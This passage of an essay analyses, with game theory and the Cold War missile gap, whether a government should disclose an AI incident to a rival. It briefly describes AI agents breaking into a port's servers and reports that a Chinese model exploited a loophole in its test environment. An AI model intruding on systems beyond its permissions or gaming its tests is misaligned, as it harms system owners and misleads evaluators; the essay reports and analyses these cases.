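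In the prisoner's dilemma, reassuring A about B's intentions doesn't change A's choice, because A would race anyway. A report can help only by changing the payoffs. Suppose both governments conclude from the port break-in that racing is much more dangerous than they thought, and each subtracts 2 from every outcome in which anyone races. Racing while the other slows is now worth 2, less than the 3 from slowing together. Slowing alone is worth −1, and racing together is worth 0. The game is now a stag hunt, and both countries will slow if each is confident enough that the other will.

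If A hides the break-in, only A's payoffs change. B still does better by racing, whatever A does, and A expects this and races too. Both would also race after a report if B blamed A's carelessness and saw no danger in its own models. Racing also remains the better choice for both if each government subtracts less than 1 for the danger, and a break-in that copied a few files might not lead either of them to subtract as much as 1.

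In the stag hunt, a report can help by changing what B expects A to do. A promise to slow down is not very convincing, because A benefits if B slows even when A intends to race, and so would make the promise either way. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out this problem in 1990. A report is more persuasive because it gives A's legislators a reason to demand a halt, and a government determined to race would rather not give them one. If B is playing a prisoner's dilemma, however, it learns from the same report only that A may soon stop, giving B a chance to get ahead.

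*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. They are high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that takes advantage, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. Trust corresponds to p, and the other four correspond to the outcomes in the tables. An incident report can plausibly affect trust and the perceived shared loss, but it does little to protect a country that slows alone, which is the official's main worry.

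Askell and colleagues also point out that AI development may be a race to stay ahead, with no finish. The two countries would then choose repeatedly whether to slow down. Each could slow a little, watch the other and speed up again if it had to, so A would risk a few weeks of its lead at a time.

### What B might make of a report

By reporting an incident, A may unintentionally convince B that it needs agents as capable as A's. The incident shows what A's AI can do, much as Sputnik showed what Soviet rockets could do.

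In September 2026, after American companies had disclosed a series of AI incidents, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters that Chinese developers might be unable to perceive the kind of risk that American ones were describing. He said they "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel it too, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks. Huawei is China's main supplier of AI computing equipment, so Xu has a commercial interest in faster development. His remark also doesn't show that Beijing would respond the same way to a confidential report.

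Chinese developers may already have met some of these risks. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke mentions that the American firm Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its test environment. She also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". An American report might therefore alert Chinese engineers to a fault in systems they already have. Thorbecke concludes that each side knows very little about the risks in what the other is building.

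The official's formula counts only the time A loses in a pause, so it leaves out any increase in B's speed. If the port report led B to work 10 per cent faster for a year, A would lose 1.2 months of its lead without pausing, as much as the expected loss in the original example. But B might not be able to speed up that much, particularly if it was short of chips. A report would also reveal less if companies had already published accounts of similar break-ins.

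B might instead suspect a trick. Hall, Che and Baptista report in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that after Amodei and others called for slower development, Chinese researchers and state media argued that slowing the most advanced models could help preserve the American lead. Some commentators presented such calls as an attempt to hold back competitors rather than simply a response to safety concerns. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman's criticism of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xin Qiang, a Fudan University expert on the United States, told the newspaper that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages.

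This suspicion has some basis. Chen notes that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while preserving the American lead over China. If both countries stopped for the same length of time, the leader would keep its advantage, as in the example of the six-month halt.

B should be less suspicious of a report that contains no requests than of an appeal to slow down. A can also include facts for B to check, such as the times when A's agents entered the port's servers. But even a request for help might worry B. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint testing of AI models could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. If A asked the port operator to search its servers and share the results, B might wonder whether A was trying to learn about B's defences.

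Washington could be similarly suspicious of a report from China. If Beijing admitted an incident and proposed that both countries stop at the current American level, US officials might see the proposal as an attempt to catch up. Bessent already cites dangerous Chinese models as a reason for keeping the lead, and a Chinese admission would give him another example.

### The missile gap

Governments can be badly wrong about who is ahead. Between 1957 and 1961, many American leaders believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, or soon would. They called this the "missile gap".

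Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief that his country was ahead in missiles by boasting that its factories were turning them out "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of them as early as 1959. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Khrushchev hoped that the Americans would give up a race they thought they were losing, but they built faster. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

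Photographs from U-2 spy planes had already given Eisenhower reason to doubt the missile gap, but he kept that intelligence secret, and Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers came from the Air Force, which wanted more missiles. An AI company that wants tighter chip controls or lighter regulation likewise has a reason to describe the American lead as fragile.

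An official who made the same mistake about AI might well hide an incident that the country could report without losing its lead. A country seven months ahead would still lead after a three-month pause, but its leaders won't risk one if they think they are only two months ahead. Leaders who overestimate their lead may make the opposite mistake and report an incident without first seeking any assurance from B.

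The Soviet Union also hid a missile accident. On 24 October 1960, a new long-range missile exploded on its launch pad in Kazakhstan, killing dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces. Soviet officials announced that he had died in a plane crash, and the public didn't learn about the explosion until 1989. The Soviet government routinely concealed accidents, so it might have hidden this one even without a missile race. But an honest account would have undermined Khrushchev's boasts by showing that the programme was in trouble.

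Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly disclosing how many missiles it had. A follower that pretends to be ahead gives up that option, because it can't admit its failures without exposing the pretence. American satellite photographs of Soviet launch sites eventually settled the question of the missile gap. Satellites can find data centres but can't measure an unreleased model's capabilities, so a similar mistake about AI might take longer to correct.
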